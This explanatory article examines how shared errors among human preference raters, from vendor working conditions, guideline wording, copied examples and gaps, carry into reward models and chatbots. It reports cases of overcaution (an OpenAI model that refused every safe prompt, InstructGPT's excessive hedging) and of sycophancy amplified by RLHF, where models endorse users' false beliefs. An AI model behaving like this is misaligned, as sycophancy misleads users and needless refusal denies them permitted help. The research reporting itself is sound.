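Raters of Bard, the Google chatbot that preceded Gemini, had only minutes to judge an answer, according to Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’*, which draws on a Bloomberg investigation of Google's internal documents. For some answers, the instructions were to rely on what the raters knew or on a quick web search, and included the line "You do not need to perform a rigorous fact check."

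One training example was about the right dose of lisinopril, a drug for high blood pressure. If a chatbot suggests a plausible but wrong dose, most raters without medical training will miss the error in a few minutes, so a second or third rater adds little protection. Pay per task can have a similar effect, and may have done so when Anthropic's raters rewarded replies with dead links.

Sustained strain, for instance from reading about abuse or violence, may also lead raters to favour replies that offer immediate and unconditional comfort, as Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) suggest in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*. If a fraction f of the labels come from strained raters, and strain raises the probability of choosing the comforting reply by δ, that reply's overall share of wins rises by fδ. For example, if f is one fifth and δ is 15 percentage points, the share rises by 3 points.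 Hiring more people to work under the same conditions doesn't reduce this increase.

The paper also includes a case with 1,000 raters in groups of 200, where raters in the same group share working conditions. If the correlation within a group is 0.1, each group is equivalent to fewer than ten independent raters, and all 1,000 are equivalent to about 48.

These numbers are all illustrative. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose a hypothesis and a plan for testing it, and say that nobody has directly measured the correlation among preference raters. The evidence that this kind of work causes strain comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling, and may not apply to choosing between chatbot replies.

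Their proposed pilot study would look for unusually comforting language in the outputs of three versions of a public model. It would test whether the method can measure such language reliably, but a positive result would not show that strained raters had caused the language. A direct test would need records of what each rater read and for how long, and vendors and developers rarely share those records.

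### What reporters have learned about vendors

Today's commercial chatbots rely on far more people than InstructGPT did. According to an internal document Cox obtained, OpenAI projects can include more than ten thousand contractors. Two of the contractors Cox interviewed worked for the vendor Mercor. The company told him it removes people if it confirms they used AI for a task.

Google hires thousands of raters through the vendor GlobalLogic to judge Gemini and its AI search summaries, according to The Guardian's *How thousands of 'overworked, underpaid' humans train Google's AI to seem smart* (2025), which draws on interviews with ten current and former workers. The Nation (2025) cites an estimate by a woman who works with GlobalLogic raters that Google has up to 12,000 AI workers across seven to ten contractors.

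A large group of raters can still have similar backgrounds. According to WIRED, as quoted by Slashdot, GlobalLogic's "super rater" program required a master's degree or a PhD and typically attracted writers, teachers and people from creative fields. This is a sensible way to find good judges of prose, but it could also produce a team that rewards polished writing more than most users would.

The number of vendors may matter more than the number of people. Suppose 12,000 raters work for a single vendor, and any two of them have an error correlation of 0.1. Together they provide about as much information as 10 independent raters. If the same people are split equally among ten vendors, and errors are correlated only within each vendor, they provide as much as about 99. This advantage largely disappears if the developer gives every vendor the same training materials and answer key.

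Workers' complaints suggest that some vendors train people too little. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a Communications Workers of America report on US data workers, lists inadequate training, time pressure and unclear evaluation metrics among their problems. Workers who don't know how a vendor will evaluate them may copy whatever seems to have worked for their colleagues.

None of this reporting compares the labels of raters from different vendors. It shows that common causes exist, but not how much they make raters' errors correlate.

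### The case for training

Many people failed ChaosNLI's easy entry test, which suggests that a developer would get many worthless labels without screening. One contractor, who has worked on models for several companies, told Cox about either choosing replies at random or deliberately choosing the worst one. Averaging can reduce the noise from random choices, but several raters who deliberately chose the worst reply would bias the labels in the same direction.

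Many policies are also impossible to apply without training. A person who has never read the policy on slurs can only guess whether it allows explanations, and most people may guess the same way, so untrained raters can make correlated errors too. Training gives raters a common standard, and their questions can reveal gaps in it. OpenAI amended its instructions for InstructGPT when they proved confusing, and all 19 raters who answered its survey agreed that the instructions made their task clear.

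A hypothetical comparison shows when the benefits of training outweigh the risk. Suppose untrained raters are right 70 percent of the time and err independently. Training raises their accuracy to 90 percent on most items but teaches them a mistake that lowers it to 10 percent on the other 5 percent of items.

| Raters per item | Majority error, untrained | Majority error, trained |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 14% |
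| 5 | 16.3% | 5.8% |
| 15 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 25 | 1.7% | 5.0% |

With one to five raters per item, training clearly does more good than harm, even though it teaches everyone the same mistake. The untrained raters match the trained ones only at about 15 per item, and only because the example assumes their errors are independent.

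## How do written guidelines give everyone the same error?

All the raters on a project usually work from the same written guidelines, whatever their backgrounds and whichever vendor hired them, so a flaw in the guidelines can affect everyone's labels.

Written guidelines can give raters the same error in four ways. A rule may be wrong or one-sided, so that raters who follow it carefully give wrong labels. Raters may copy the worked examples instead of applying the general rule. The wording may bias them toward certain answers. Or the guidelines may leave out some kind of case, and raters may all make the same assumption about it.

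### Imposing one view or asking for many

How much the guidelines should influence raters depends on what the labels are for. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) distinguish prescriptive from descriptive guidelines. Prescriptive guidelines set out one view, which raters apply even if they disagree. A social media company needs such labels to train a filter that enforces its content policy. Under descriptive guidelines, raters give their own views, which suits a researcher studying how opinions about hate speech differ.

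Röttger and colleagues don't consider either approach better in general, but they argue that dataset builders should choose one deliberately. Otherwise, the labels neither reflect one view consistently nor show clearly what different people think.

To illustrate the difference, they randomly divided 60 raters into three groups of 20, which all labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The descriptive group answered the question "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" The prescriptive group answered "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" and received detailed guidelines. A control group answered the same question as the prescriptive group but received only a short definition.

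| Group | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Prescriptive | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Control | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Fleiss' kappa corrects agreement for chance, so 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The descriptive group's agreement of 73.9 percent isn't far above chance. Kappa and percent agreement together imply that this group used the rarer of the two labels about 20 percent of the time. People labelling at random in those proportions would agree on about 68 percent of posts.

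The detailed guidelines seem to have raised agreement, since the control group agreed no more than the descriptive group did. The two groups also didn't differ systematically in which posts their raters disagreed about. Röttger and colleagues conclude that raters with little guidance tend to apply their own views.

### When agreement is the goal

Prescriptive guidelines are supposed to make labels agree, so the resulting correlation is not in itself a fault, and by that measure the prescriptive group's guidelines worked well. Guidelines cause an error only where they lead raters away from the target standard. The experiment can't reveal that kind of error because it measured how consistently raters applied the guidelines, not whether their labels were correct.

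Suppose the guidelines contradict the company's policy on 10 percent of posts. Raters apply the guidelines as written just under 97 percent of the time, and their slips are independent. Two raters will then agree on 93.7 percent of posts, as in the experiment. They would agree exactly as often if the guidelines matched the policy on every post. But the majority label of 20 raters will be wrong on about 10 percent of posts with the flawed guidelines, and almost never with the correct ones.

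Under descriptive guidelines, labels should record each rater's own opinion, so pushing raters toward agreement is an error. If a survey about hate speech opened with a company's definition, some people might apply that definition and report the result as their own opinion.

Raters who follow prescriptive guidelines can still be wrong, because developers usually write guidelines to carry out a policy, and the guidelines may not match it. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes such policies at OpenAI. A content policy defines which requests are unsafe, and a behaviour policy defines how the model should respond to them. Researchers then turn these policies into instructions for raters.

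In the paper's simplified example, the model should refuse a request, and raters score its replies from 1 to 7. A reply that briefly apologizes and says the model can't help gets a 7. Raters deduct a point for each fault, such as judgmental language, and give a 1 to any reply with forbidden content. If the researchers make a mistake when they turn the policy into rules like these, raters can follow the rules perfectly and still give labels that contradict the policy.

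Röttger and colleagues see disagreement under prescriptive guidelines as a call to action, because either raters have misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines are inadequate. Looking for disagreement helps to find vague rules, but not clear rules that are wrong, because raters who follow such a rule make the same error and agree with each other.

One advantage of written rules over habits that raters share without noticing is that other people can read and challenge them, provided the developer publishes them in enough detail. The 2026 audit of research papers found enough detail for only a minority of labelling tasks.

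### A wrong or one-sided rule

OpenAI's example policies call for a brief apology and a refusal when someone asks for help with a crime, and a refusal with an apology that acknowledges the person's distress when someone wants to hurt themselves. If the researchers had accidentally written the rule for brief refusals into the instructions for both cases, careful raters would have given top scores to curt replies to people in distress, and only raters who ignored the instructions might have gotten these cases right.

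Guidelines can also contain a sensible rule but nothing to keep raters from taking it too far. OpenAI told the InstructGPT raters to reward epistemic humility, which means admitting the limits of one's knowledge. The finished model sometimes hedged too much. It could respond to a simple question by saying there was no one answer and listing several possibilities, even when one answer was fairly clear.

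Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the instruction was partly responsible. Raters may have tended to favour replies that hedged, and the reward model may then have learned to score hedging highly. This is plausible, but they didn't test it. They don't report how often raters preferred the more hedged of two replies, or whether raters without the instruction would have done so less often. Raters might have favoured hedging even without the instruction, because people may mistake caution for expertise.

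A developer could test this directly by randomly dividing raters into two groups, leaving the humility rule out of one group's guidelines, and having both groups judge the same pairs of replies.

As a counterweight, OpenAI's instructions for the final evaluation included the example of a user who asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail. The model should point out that the premise is false, rather than reply that the reason is unclear. The instructions changed during the project, so the raters who labelled the training data may not have seen this example.

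OpenAI also required raters to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness when labelling the training data, but reversed that order for most tasks in the final evaluation. Raters in the final evaluation could still prefer a much more helpful reply if it was only slightly less truthful or harmless and the subject wasn't high-stakes, such as medicine or law.

Suppose a user asks for an email that solicits money for a fake charity. One reply contains a convincing email, and the other declines. A rater should prefer the email under OpenAI's training instructions but the refusal under its evaluation instructions. If someone checked the training labels against the evaluation instructions, the raters would all seem to have made the same mistake, even though each had followed the training instructions correctly.

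The researchers made this choice because teaching the model when to refuse would have required difficult design decisions, which they left for later work. But they also say that truthfulness and harmlessness are what they really care about, and they knew the training rule was one-sided by that standard. The change of priorities is well documented, but the paper doesn't report how many training labels would have been different under the evaluation rule.

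Definitions can be one-sided too. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (Vidgen, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) presents a preliminary safety test from a consortium of companies and universities, covering seven categories of hazard, such as violent crimes, hate and suicide. The definition of violent crimes excludes purely emotional or psychological harm, and none of the other six categories clearly covers a reply that encourages someone to humiliate and isolate their partner. People who applied the categories as written might all pass such a reply. That would follow the benchmark's definitions, but it would be an error if the label should record whether the reply could hurt someone.

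### Examples that raters copy

Worked examples make abstract rules easier to understand, but people may imitate them too closely. Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Blame the Annotator*, studied 14 benchmarks that test how well models understand language. Crowdworkers had written the test items, mostly questions, after reading instructions with a handful of examples. For each benchmark, the researchers found the most common word pattern in the examples and counted how often it appeared in the crowdworkers' items.

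| Benchmark | Pattern | Share of examples in the instructions | Share of test items |
|---|---|---|---|
| MC-TACO, questions about duration | "How long did" and similar | 100% | 87.6% |
| DROP | "How many yards", "How many points" and similar | 70% | 62.5% |
| QUOREF | "What is the name" and similar | 36.4% | 60% |
| HybridQA | "Which is", "Which was" and similar | 29.4% | 15.1% |

On average across the 14 benchmarks, the pattern appeared in 72.7 percent of the examples and 60.5 percent of the collected items. In five of them, including QUOREF, it was more common in the collected items than in the examples.

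These counts don't prove that people copied the examples, because "How long" is a natural way to ask about duration, and the researchers and crowdworkers may have chosen it independently. Parmar and colleagues therefore ran a small experiment in which ten participants wrote questions for two of the tasks, with and without examples in the instructions. "How long" appeared in 68 percent of the duration questions written with examples and 38 percent of those written without. For QUOREF, "What is the name" appeared in 32 percent of questions written with examples and 8 percent of those written without.

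Participants would therefore probably have written more than half of the "how long" questions this way without the examples, but the examples seem to have caused most of the "What is the name" questions. With ten participants, the exact percentages mean little, but the difference is large in both tasks.

The researchers also measured the effect on models, using seven of the benchmarks. They trained relatively small models only on items that followed the pattern, then tested them on both kinds of items. The models' average F1 score, which falls with both misses and false alarms, was 55.9 out of 100 on items that followed the pattern and 42.2 on items that didn't. Training on all the data, including items without the pattern, narrowed the gap, with scores of 56.4 and 52.4. This suggests that difficulty alone doesn't explain the first gap, although the full training set was also larger, which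 makes the comparison imperfect.

The gap was smaller for larger models, which scored 54.5, against 50.0 after training only on the pattern. But the researchers didn't test a larger model on DROP, where the smaller one had lost 44 points. Without DROP, the smaller models' gap was about 8.6 points, so the larger models' gap of 4.5 was about half as large. Models have grown much larger since 2022 and may be less sensitive still.

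The crowdworkers in these projects wrote text, and so do some raters on safety projects, such as the workers who tried to provoke Anthropic's model into bad behaviour. If every sample attack in their instructions were about weapons, they might write few prompts about fraud. Raters who only choose between labels can't copy a phrase, but they might compare each new reply with the examples and overlook harms that don't resemble any of them, though the study didn't test this.

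### Wording that primes

Ordinary words in an instruction can also influence people. Hansen and Søgaard examined CCPE-M, a collection of conversations about films in which trained assistants played the part of a computer program and asked people about their tastes. Of the 324 words in the assistants' guidelines, 20 were forms of "like". The assistants used the word in their first message in 72 percent of the conversations. When they did, the other person used the verb "like" in their first reply 58 percent of the time.

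To see whether this mattered, Hansen and Søgaard trained the language model BERT to recognize whether a sentence expressed a preference, and of what kind. They then replaced the verb "like" in 219 places in the test data with other expressions. They trained a second version after replacing "like" in 401 places in the training data with phrases such as "get a kick out of", none of which they used as replacements in the test data. They also tested both versions on Reddit comments about films. The table shows F1 scores out of 100.

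| Test data | Trained on original wording | Trained on varied wording |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 79.1 | 78.7 |
| "love" | 78.8 | 78.9 |
| "was incredibly affected by" | 75.0 | 77.4 |
| "have as my all time favorite movie" | 74.4 | 76.9 |
| "am out of this world passionate about" | 73.8 | 78.2 |
| Reddit comments | 65.9 | 67.5 |

The paper's headline result, a drop of 5.3 points, comes from the longest and oddest replacement. Replacing "like" with "love", an ordinary synonym, made almost no difference. With varied training data, the drop for the longest phrase shrank to 0.5 points, which is good evidence that the narrow wording of the original training data caused most of it.

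The larger drop of 13.2 points on the Reddit comments is much harder to attribute to the guidelines. Varying the training data recovered only 1.6 of those points. The Reddit sample contained 211 sentences, so that improvement amounts to roughly three sentences and could easily be chance. Reddit comments also differ from the conversations because people typed them rather than speaking. Hansen and Søgaard attribute only part of the drop to guideline bias.

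People often say "like" when talking about films, so the guidelines may not be the only reason it was so common. In a separate experiment, Hansen and Søgaard told crowdworkers to imagine that someone had asked them which films they "like", "love" or "prefer", and collected 40 responses for each verb. People were considerably more likely to use a verb if it was in their instructions. This is more direct evidence of priming than the word counts.

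The order of instructions can have a similar effect. Taskmaster-1, a collection of conversations about many kinds of task, used two sets of guidelines to reduce bias. Hansen and Søgaard studied the part about booking cinema tickets. When the guidelines listed the film before the city, the film came up first in 75 percent of conversations. With the opposite order, it still came up first in 57 percent. But the order didn't always matter. People mentioned the city before the cinema about nine times in ten under both sets of guidelines.

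These experiments concern the words people choose, not the labels they give. The study of Twitter posts is weak evidence that wording alone may affect labels less. Its descriptive and control groups answered differently worded questions, one about personal feelings and the other about criteria. Yet their levels of agreement were almost the same, and judging from the kappa figures, both groups used the rarer label about 20 percent of the time. Questions that are more leading could still affect labels.

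Priming can also make labels more accurate. Röttger and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Sap and others in which targeted prompts to raters reduced but didn't eliminate racial bias in hate speech labels.

### Gaps that raters fill in

No guidelines cover every case. Röttger and colleagues point out that raters must use their own judgment where there is a gap. If raters fill the gap in different ways, the developer can notice the problem from their disagreement, but if most of them make the same assumption, the labels will look reliable.

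*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) reports measured disagreement between raters and gives the example of a user who asks how to become a serial killer. One reply answers in detail, while another refuses and mentions the legal risks. The detailed reply is more helpful, in that it follows the user's request, but the refusal is safer. A rater asked which reply is better overall must decide how much weight to give helpfulness and safety.

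The researchers collected labels both ways on replies from the first round of their project. When raters gave a single overall preference, they agreed 61.65 percent of the time. When they judged the two qualities separately, they agreed 69.00 percent of the time on helpfulness and 66.53 percent on safety. The researchers also inspected 10 percent of the labels, approving at least 90 percent of the separate judgments but fewer than 80 percent of the overall ones.

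The improvement is modest, since two people who choose at random between two replies agree half the time. Higher agreement also doesn't prove that the separate labels were more correct, although the higher approval rate points that way. The paper's explanation is that raters who answer separate questions don't have to weigh the two goals against each other. If so, raters had been weighing them differently, which is less dangerous than all weighing them wrongly in the same way. With separate questions, the developer still has to decide how much safety should count against helpfulness, but can do so openly during training.

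A case from OpenAI suggests how raters can fill a gap in their instructions with the same assumption. When some raters ranked replies to users who had mentioned self-harm, they favoured replies with the phone number of a US suicide hotline, which would not have helped users in other countries. Mu and colleagues give this as an example of what can happen when instructions are underspecified and raters have to rely on their personal biases.

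The researchers observed the raters' preference, but their explanation for it is an interpretation. They don't report how many raters had this preference, where those raters lived or what the instructions said about location, and they didn't compare the labels with ones collected under fuller instructions. The raters may have assumed that the user was American, or they may have valued a specific number over general advice without thinking about where the user lived.

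If most of a pool shares such an assumption, extra raters won't help. A sentence in the guidelines reminding raters that users live all over the world might prevent most of these errors. OpenAI's instructions for the final InstructGPT evaluation included a general reminder like this, warning that "the president" doesn't necessarily mean the US president.

Another solution is to state where the user is. The MLCommons benchmark specification describes an adult chatting in English with a general-purpose assistant, in the cultural and geographic context of Western Europe and North America. This narrows the target standard, but it also makes the assumption visible, so a developer in Kenya can see that the benchmark's verdicts may not apply there. The stated context is still too broad for the hotline case, because a US number won't help someone in Germany.

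Explanations like the one for the hotline case are hard to confirm because raters seldom record which guideline they relied on for a label. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) points out that this loses the link between the rule and the label, and proposes recording the relevant guidelines with every item. The paper found only one earlier project, on antisemitism, that had required this. If OpenAI's raters had kept such records, the researchers could have checked whether the ones who chose the hotline were misreading a rule or had no rule to apply.

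### A gap that made a model refuse everything

Mu and colleagues also describe a gap in rater instructions that had a measured effect. They wanted a model that refused unsafe requests but answered safe ones, including those on sensitive subjects, such as a request to classify a harmful text. The raters had labelled similar prompts for several months. For each prompt, the raters collected four replies from a model and scored them from 1 to 7. The instructions asked for a varied set of replies but didn't specify how many of the safe prompts should include a refusal.

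That mattered because a reward model learns from comparisons. To learn that refusing a safe request is bad, it needs examples in which a refusal gets a low score. Only a third of the data for safe prompts contained such examples. Across the whole safety dataset, refusals that raters scored highly outnumbered those they scored poorly by three to one.

The first model trained on this data refused every safe prompt in the evaluation set. It also got a perfect safety score, since a model that refuses everything never produces forbidden content. Safety data caused this problem even though it made up only about 1 percent of the reward model's training data.

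To fix it, the researchers replaced one of the poorer replies to every safe prompt with a refusal from a list of about 50. In a later evaluation by members of the research team, a model trained on the corrected data answered about 85 percent of safe prompts, compared with 98 percent for a model trained without the safety data. Because the correction targeted the missing refusals, the improvement is good evidence that their absence had led the earlier model to refuse everything.

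This could have happened without any individual score being wrong. The raters had left out the same kind of reply, which is reasonable when a request is harmless and nobody has asked for a refusal. Checking each score against the policy could have turned up no errors.

Mu and colleagues say collecting good human data takes weekly reviews of a sample of labels to look for gaps in the instructions. They also had to explain to the raters what they meant by "diverse" replies and add concrete examples. But they discovered the shortage of refusals only after training a model on the data.

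## Do shared labelling errors reach trained models?

OpenAI's model that refused every safe prompt shows that a gap in the labels can change how a trained model behaves. Showing the same for mistakes that raters share is harder, because it requires two models whose training differs only in whether the labels contain the mistake. The mathematics of reward models predicts that shared mistakes will affect the trained model, and an experiment with labels from different social groups suggests that modest differences between raters carry over to models. Most claims about well-known chatbots rest on weaker evidence, usually a resemblance between the model and the people who labelled its data.

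### How a reward model learns a mistake

To train a reward model on pairs of replies, the developer adjusts the scores, r, that it gives them so as to reduce this loss:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ turns a difference in scores into the probability that a rater will choose the first reply. Equal scores give 50 percent, and a lead of two points gives 88 percent. When many raters have judged the same pair, the loss is lowest if the predicted probability for each reply equals the share of raters who chose it. If 80 percent chose reply A over reply B, A's lead will be log(0.80 / 0.20), or 1.39 points.

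Suppose that raters also press the wrong button 10 percent of the time, at random. A then wins 74 percent of the comparisons (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1), and its lead shrinks to 1.05 points. The reward model is less certain, but it still ranks A first. Because these slips are unrelated to the replies' content, the reward model doesn't learn from them to favour any particular kind of reply.

A shared habit does. In the hypothetical case of strained raters from Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, comforting replies win 53 percent of comparisons with equally good replies instead of 50 percent. The reward model fits this by giving them a lead of log(0.53 / 0.47), or 0.12 points. If the same preference appears across a whole class of prompts, the scores amount to this:

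score of a comforting reply = quality + 0.12

score of any other reply = quality

The size of the bonus depends on how far the labels lean on average. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that correlation between raters doesn't change that average, but it means a small group of similar raters may produce a bonus well above or below what a larger group would.

A reward model can learn a general pattern from raters' shared mistakes only if the mislabelled replies have a common feature that it can detect in the text. For example, Anthropic's raters often rewarded replies with dead links. The text shows that a reply contains a link, but usually not whether the link works, so a reward model trained on these labels would tend to favour links in general. Without such a feature, the model might memorize some of the mistakes but would not extend them to new replies.

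### How further training can amplify it

The developer next trains the language model to earn high scores, with a penalty of strength λ for moving too far from its starting point. In the ideal case, training multiplies the starting probability of each reply by e^(r/λ), where r is the reply's score, and then rescales so the probabilities add up to one. A bonus of 0.12 for comforting replies therefore multiplies the odds of a comforting reply, relative to an equally good reply without the bonus, by e^(0.12/λ).

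The table shows what this does to the share of comforting replies, assuming that they are otherwise no better or worse than the rest.

| Penalty (λ) | Odds multiplied by | Share after training, if 50% before | Share after training, if 1% before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.13 | 53% | 1.1% |
| 0.1 | 3.3 | 77% | 3.2% |
| 0.05 | 11 | 92% | 10% |

With a weak penalty, a raters' habit that changed only three choices in a hundred can show up in nine out of ten of the trained model's replies. The change in percentage points is much smaller if the starting model rarely gives such replies.

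Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a general version of this result for any behaviour that a reply either shows or doesn't show:

change in the behaviour's frequency = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

Here p is the behaviour's frequency in the starting model, m₁ is the average of e^(r/λ) over replies that show the behaviour, m₀ is the average over replies that don't, and Z is the average over all replies. The behaviour becomes more common exactly when m₁ is larger than m₀. When the penalty is weak, the highest scores dominate these averages, so a few replies with very high scores can determine whether the behaviour becomes more or less common.

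Training can therefore reduce a behaviour that raters like. If comforting replies tended to contain more factual errors, and the reward model penalized those errors by more than 0.12 points, training would usually make comforting replies rarer.

### A bonus for agreeing with the user

Shapira and colleagues study sycophancy, which they define as endorsing a false belief the user has expressed. They show that a reward model that can fit the raters' choices exactly will favour agreement on average if the average log-odds of choosing an agreeing reply over a correcting one is above zero.

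The kind of reply that wins most comparisons can still have the lower average log-odds. Suppose that in nine pairs out of ten, 55 percent of raters choose the agreeing reply, while in the tenth pair 95 percent choose the correction. The log-odds of choosing agreement are 0.20 for each of the first nine pairs and −2.94 for the last, so their average is −0.11. The reward model will favour correction slightly, although agreement won nine of the ten pairs.

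The researchers tested publicly available reward models on factual questions where the user either added a wrong guess or objected to a language model's first answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 replies that went along with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it. The reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 percent of prompts.

They then had a language model write several replies to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more replies made the winning reply more likely to endorse the mistake when the reward model favoured agreement, and less likely when it favoured correction.

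This is good evidence that a biased score leads to biased behaviour. It is less certain that biased labels caused the biased score, because the experiment didn't trace the reward models' bias towards agreement back to particular labels. Shapira and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Sharma and others, which found that people were more likely to prefer replies that matched the user's beliefs, even after accounting for truthfulness. That makes raters a plausible source, but the reward models may also have picked up this bias from the text their developers first trained them on.

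The researchers also conjecture that a rater who shares the user's misconception will tend to prefer the reply that repeats it. This should happen most often when the rater wrote the prompt, as in Anthropic's 2022 project. Having someone else choose between the replies would weaken the effect, unless the misconception is common throughout the pool.

### The same models trained on different groups

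*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence that differences between raters reach models. In the study, 1,095 raters in the United States and Germany each rated five replies to prompts about gender, using a five-point scale for toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities.

The researchers then trained seven open models, with between 1 billion and 14 billion parameters, on ratings from one group at a time, using the same number of ratings for each group in a comparison. They used direct preference optimization, which applies the same kind of pairwise loss directly to the language model instead of training a separate reward model. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, scored the results for toxicity and emotional awareness on a scale from 0 to 1.

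| Groups compared | How the raters differed | How the trained models differed |
|---|---|---|
| Women and men | Men had 18% lower odds of a higher toxicity rating | Toxicity 0.035 lower with women's ratings |
| Liberals and conservatives | Conservatives had 27% higher odds of a higher emotional awareness rating | Emotional awareness 0.049 higher with liberals' ratings |
| White and Black raters | Black raters had 44% higher odds of a higher emotional awareness rating | Emotional awareness 0.046 higher with white raters' ratings |

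All three differences are statistically significant when pooled across the seven models. Training on ratings of one quality didn't produce differences in the other. For example, models trained on women's toxicity ratings didn't differ in emotional awareness from those trained on men's.

Models trained on ratings from the groups who saw more emotional awareness in the replies showed less of it, possibly because these raters were easier to satisfy. If a rater gives high marks to replies that show little awareness of the user's feelings, a model can learn to give such replies.

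The effect on toxicity is small compared with the overall effect of training. Training on the full set of toxicity ratings lowered the toxicity score by 0.242, about seven times the gap between women's and men's ratings. For emotional awareness, training on the full set raised the score by only 0.083, so the gaps of 0.046 and 0.049 are more than half as large as the gain.

The study's results about social groups are less certain than its significance tests suggest. There were 138 Black participants, so each side of the comparison involving them had at most 690 ratings. Participants rated randomly chosen replies, so the groups being compared also rated partly different replies. All seven models learned from the same people's ratings, so an unusual set of raters or replies could affect every model in the same direction. Agreement among the seven models is therefore weaker evidence than agreement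 among seven experiments with new raters. Training two more sets of models on random groups of the same size would have shown how large a gap chance alone can produce.

The experiment also doesn't show that any group was wrong. The participants received short definitions of each quality and otherwise gave their own views. GPT-4o-mini gave lower scores to a model trained on conservatives' ratings, and human experts agreed with GPT-4o-mini about 85 percent of the time on 50 replies, but conservatives might have judged that model's replies differently. The result still matters for shared errors because minimizing the loss fits a model to a group's mistakes in the same way as to its tastes. If one group's labels contained a consistent mistake about as large as these differences, we should expect a model trained on those labels to learn some of it.

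*PRISM-X* (2026), a study of training models for particular people or populations, found that training on people's preferences amplified the traits they rewarded and also made replies longer. Longer replies tended to get higher ratings, though in longer conversations the researchers couldn't tell whether length made people like a model or people talked more with models they liked.

In *Population Fidelity* (2026), by contrast, tuning models for German culture improved their match with demographic groups' survey answers in 42.5 percent of 1,440 comparisons and worsened it in 49.7 percent. The figures for Mexico were similar. These tests measured survey answers, not the toxicity or warmth of replies, but they suggest that a model doesn't simply come to match whichever population its developers had in mind.

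### Does the choice of raters change which model wins?

Developers also use human judgments to choose between finished models. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, participants talked to 21 models on subjects of their choice and rated up to four opening replies from 1 to 100. The researchers ranked the models by how often each beat the others.

The ranking depended on where the participants came from. Cohere's Command model came first overall but fell to fifth in at least one region. Llama-2-7b dropped seven places among participants in Asia, and Mistral-7b rose seven places in Africa. Some of this variation is probably chance, because when the researchers repeatedly drew 100 people at random, any of the top ten models could do well. The ranking also depended on the subject of the conversation. Zephyr-7b did well on controversial subjects but not when people could talk about anything they liked.

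In a further simulation, the researchers let a small group choose its favourite model and checked how much other people liked it. Groups of 10 or 20 were more likely to choose poorly than groups of 100. When all the members came from one demographic group, people outside it tended to be less satisfied. Models picked by 100 white Americans suited the whole US sample better than models picked by a representative 100, but they left participants who weren't white worse off.

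These are differences in taste, since PRISM gave people no guidelines to misapply. But a company that recruits all its raters from one group could still choose a model that suits its users badly. The researchers didn't retrain any models on the ratings, so the experiment shows an effect only on which model gets chosen.

### What the 18.6 percent figure means

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many labels don't record real preferences at all. They report that leaving out inconsistent raters reversed the majority harm label for 18.6 percent of prompts. The labels came from *PluriHarms* (2026), a dataset in which people rated the harmfulness of prompts, not model replies, on a scale from 0 to 100.

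The researchers sorted the prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm. They measured each rater's inconsistency by how much their ratings varied within a theme, compared with random sets of the same person's ratings. Then they simulated panels of five raters and called a prompt harmful if most of the panel rated it above 50. According to an appendix, panels drawn from the more consistent half of raters reversed the label given by panels from the whole pool on 17 prompts, and panels from the less consistent half reversed it on 11. Seventeen is not exactly 18.6 percent of any whole number of prompts, so the headline figure probably comes from a slightly different calculation.

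The measure of inconsistency is questionable. A rater who gives every self-harm prompt a 90 and every privacy prompt a 20 counts as perfectly consistent, while one who carefully separates mild from severe prompts within each theme may look no more consistent than chance. The less consistent raters also gave harm ratings about 13 points lower on average, so leaving them out makes the labels stricter but not necessarily more accurate.

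The reversals show that harm labels depend on who is on the panel. They aren't evidence of correlated errors, since a mistake shared by the whole pool would cause no reversals. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering raters in this way would improve a reward model.

Some of their other examples look more like random error. One PRISM participant rated the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Noise like that should mostly cancel out over many items.

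Ali and colleagues tested whether the way of combining labels affects trained models. Toxicity fell by 0.229 when they averaged the raters' scores for each reply, by 0.158 when they used the majority's choice, and by 0.039 when they used only unanimous ratings. Raters disagreed on about 85 percent of replies, so using only unanimous ratings left far less data to learn from. The comparison between averaging and majority voting is fairer because both give one label per reply. It suggests that discarding the minority's ratings loses some useful information, at least for this task.

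### When a model resembles its raters

Much of the evidence about particular chatbots comes from researchers who noticed a behaviour in the finished model and then looked for a group of raters who might have caused it. Researchers arrived at the suspected causes of InstructGPT's excessive hedging and of the preference for US suicide hotlines in this way.

In Anthropic's 2022 project, Bai and colleagues found that their preference model could confidently prefer a sophisticated but misleading answer to an honest admission of ignorance. The raters are a plausible cause, since they did little fact-checking and rewarded answers with dead links. If they often mistook impressive answers for correct ones, the preference model would have learned the same error.

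But there are at least two other explanations. The preference model had already learned from large amounts of ordinary text, where confident explanations may be more common than admissions of ignorance. It may also have seen few comparisons in which one reply said "I don't know", in which case its scores for such replies were extrapolated from other kinds of comparison. To separate these causes, the researchers would need to check how raters labelled such pairs. If raters usually chose the honest reply, the error would have come from what the model had learned elsewhere.

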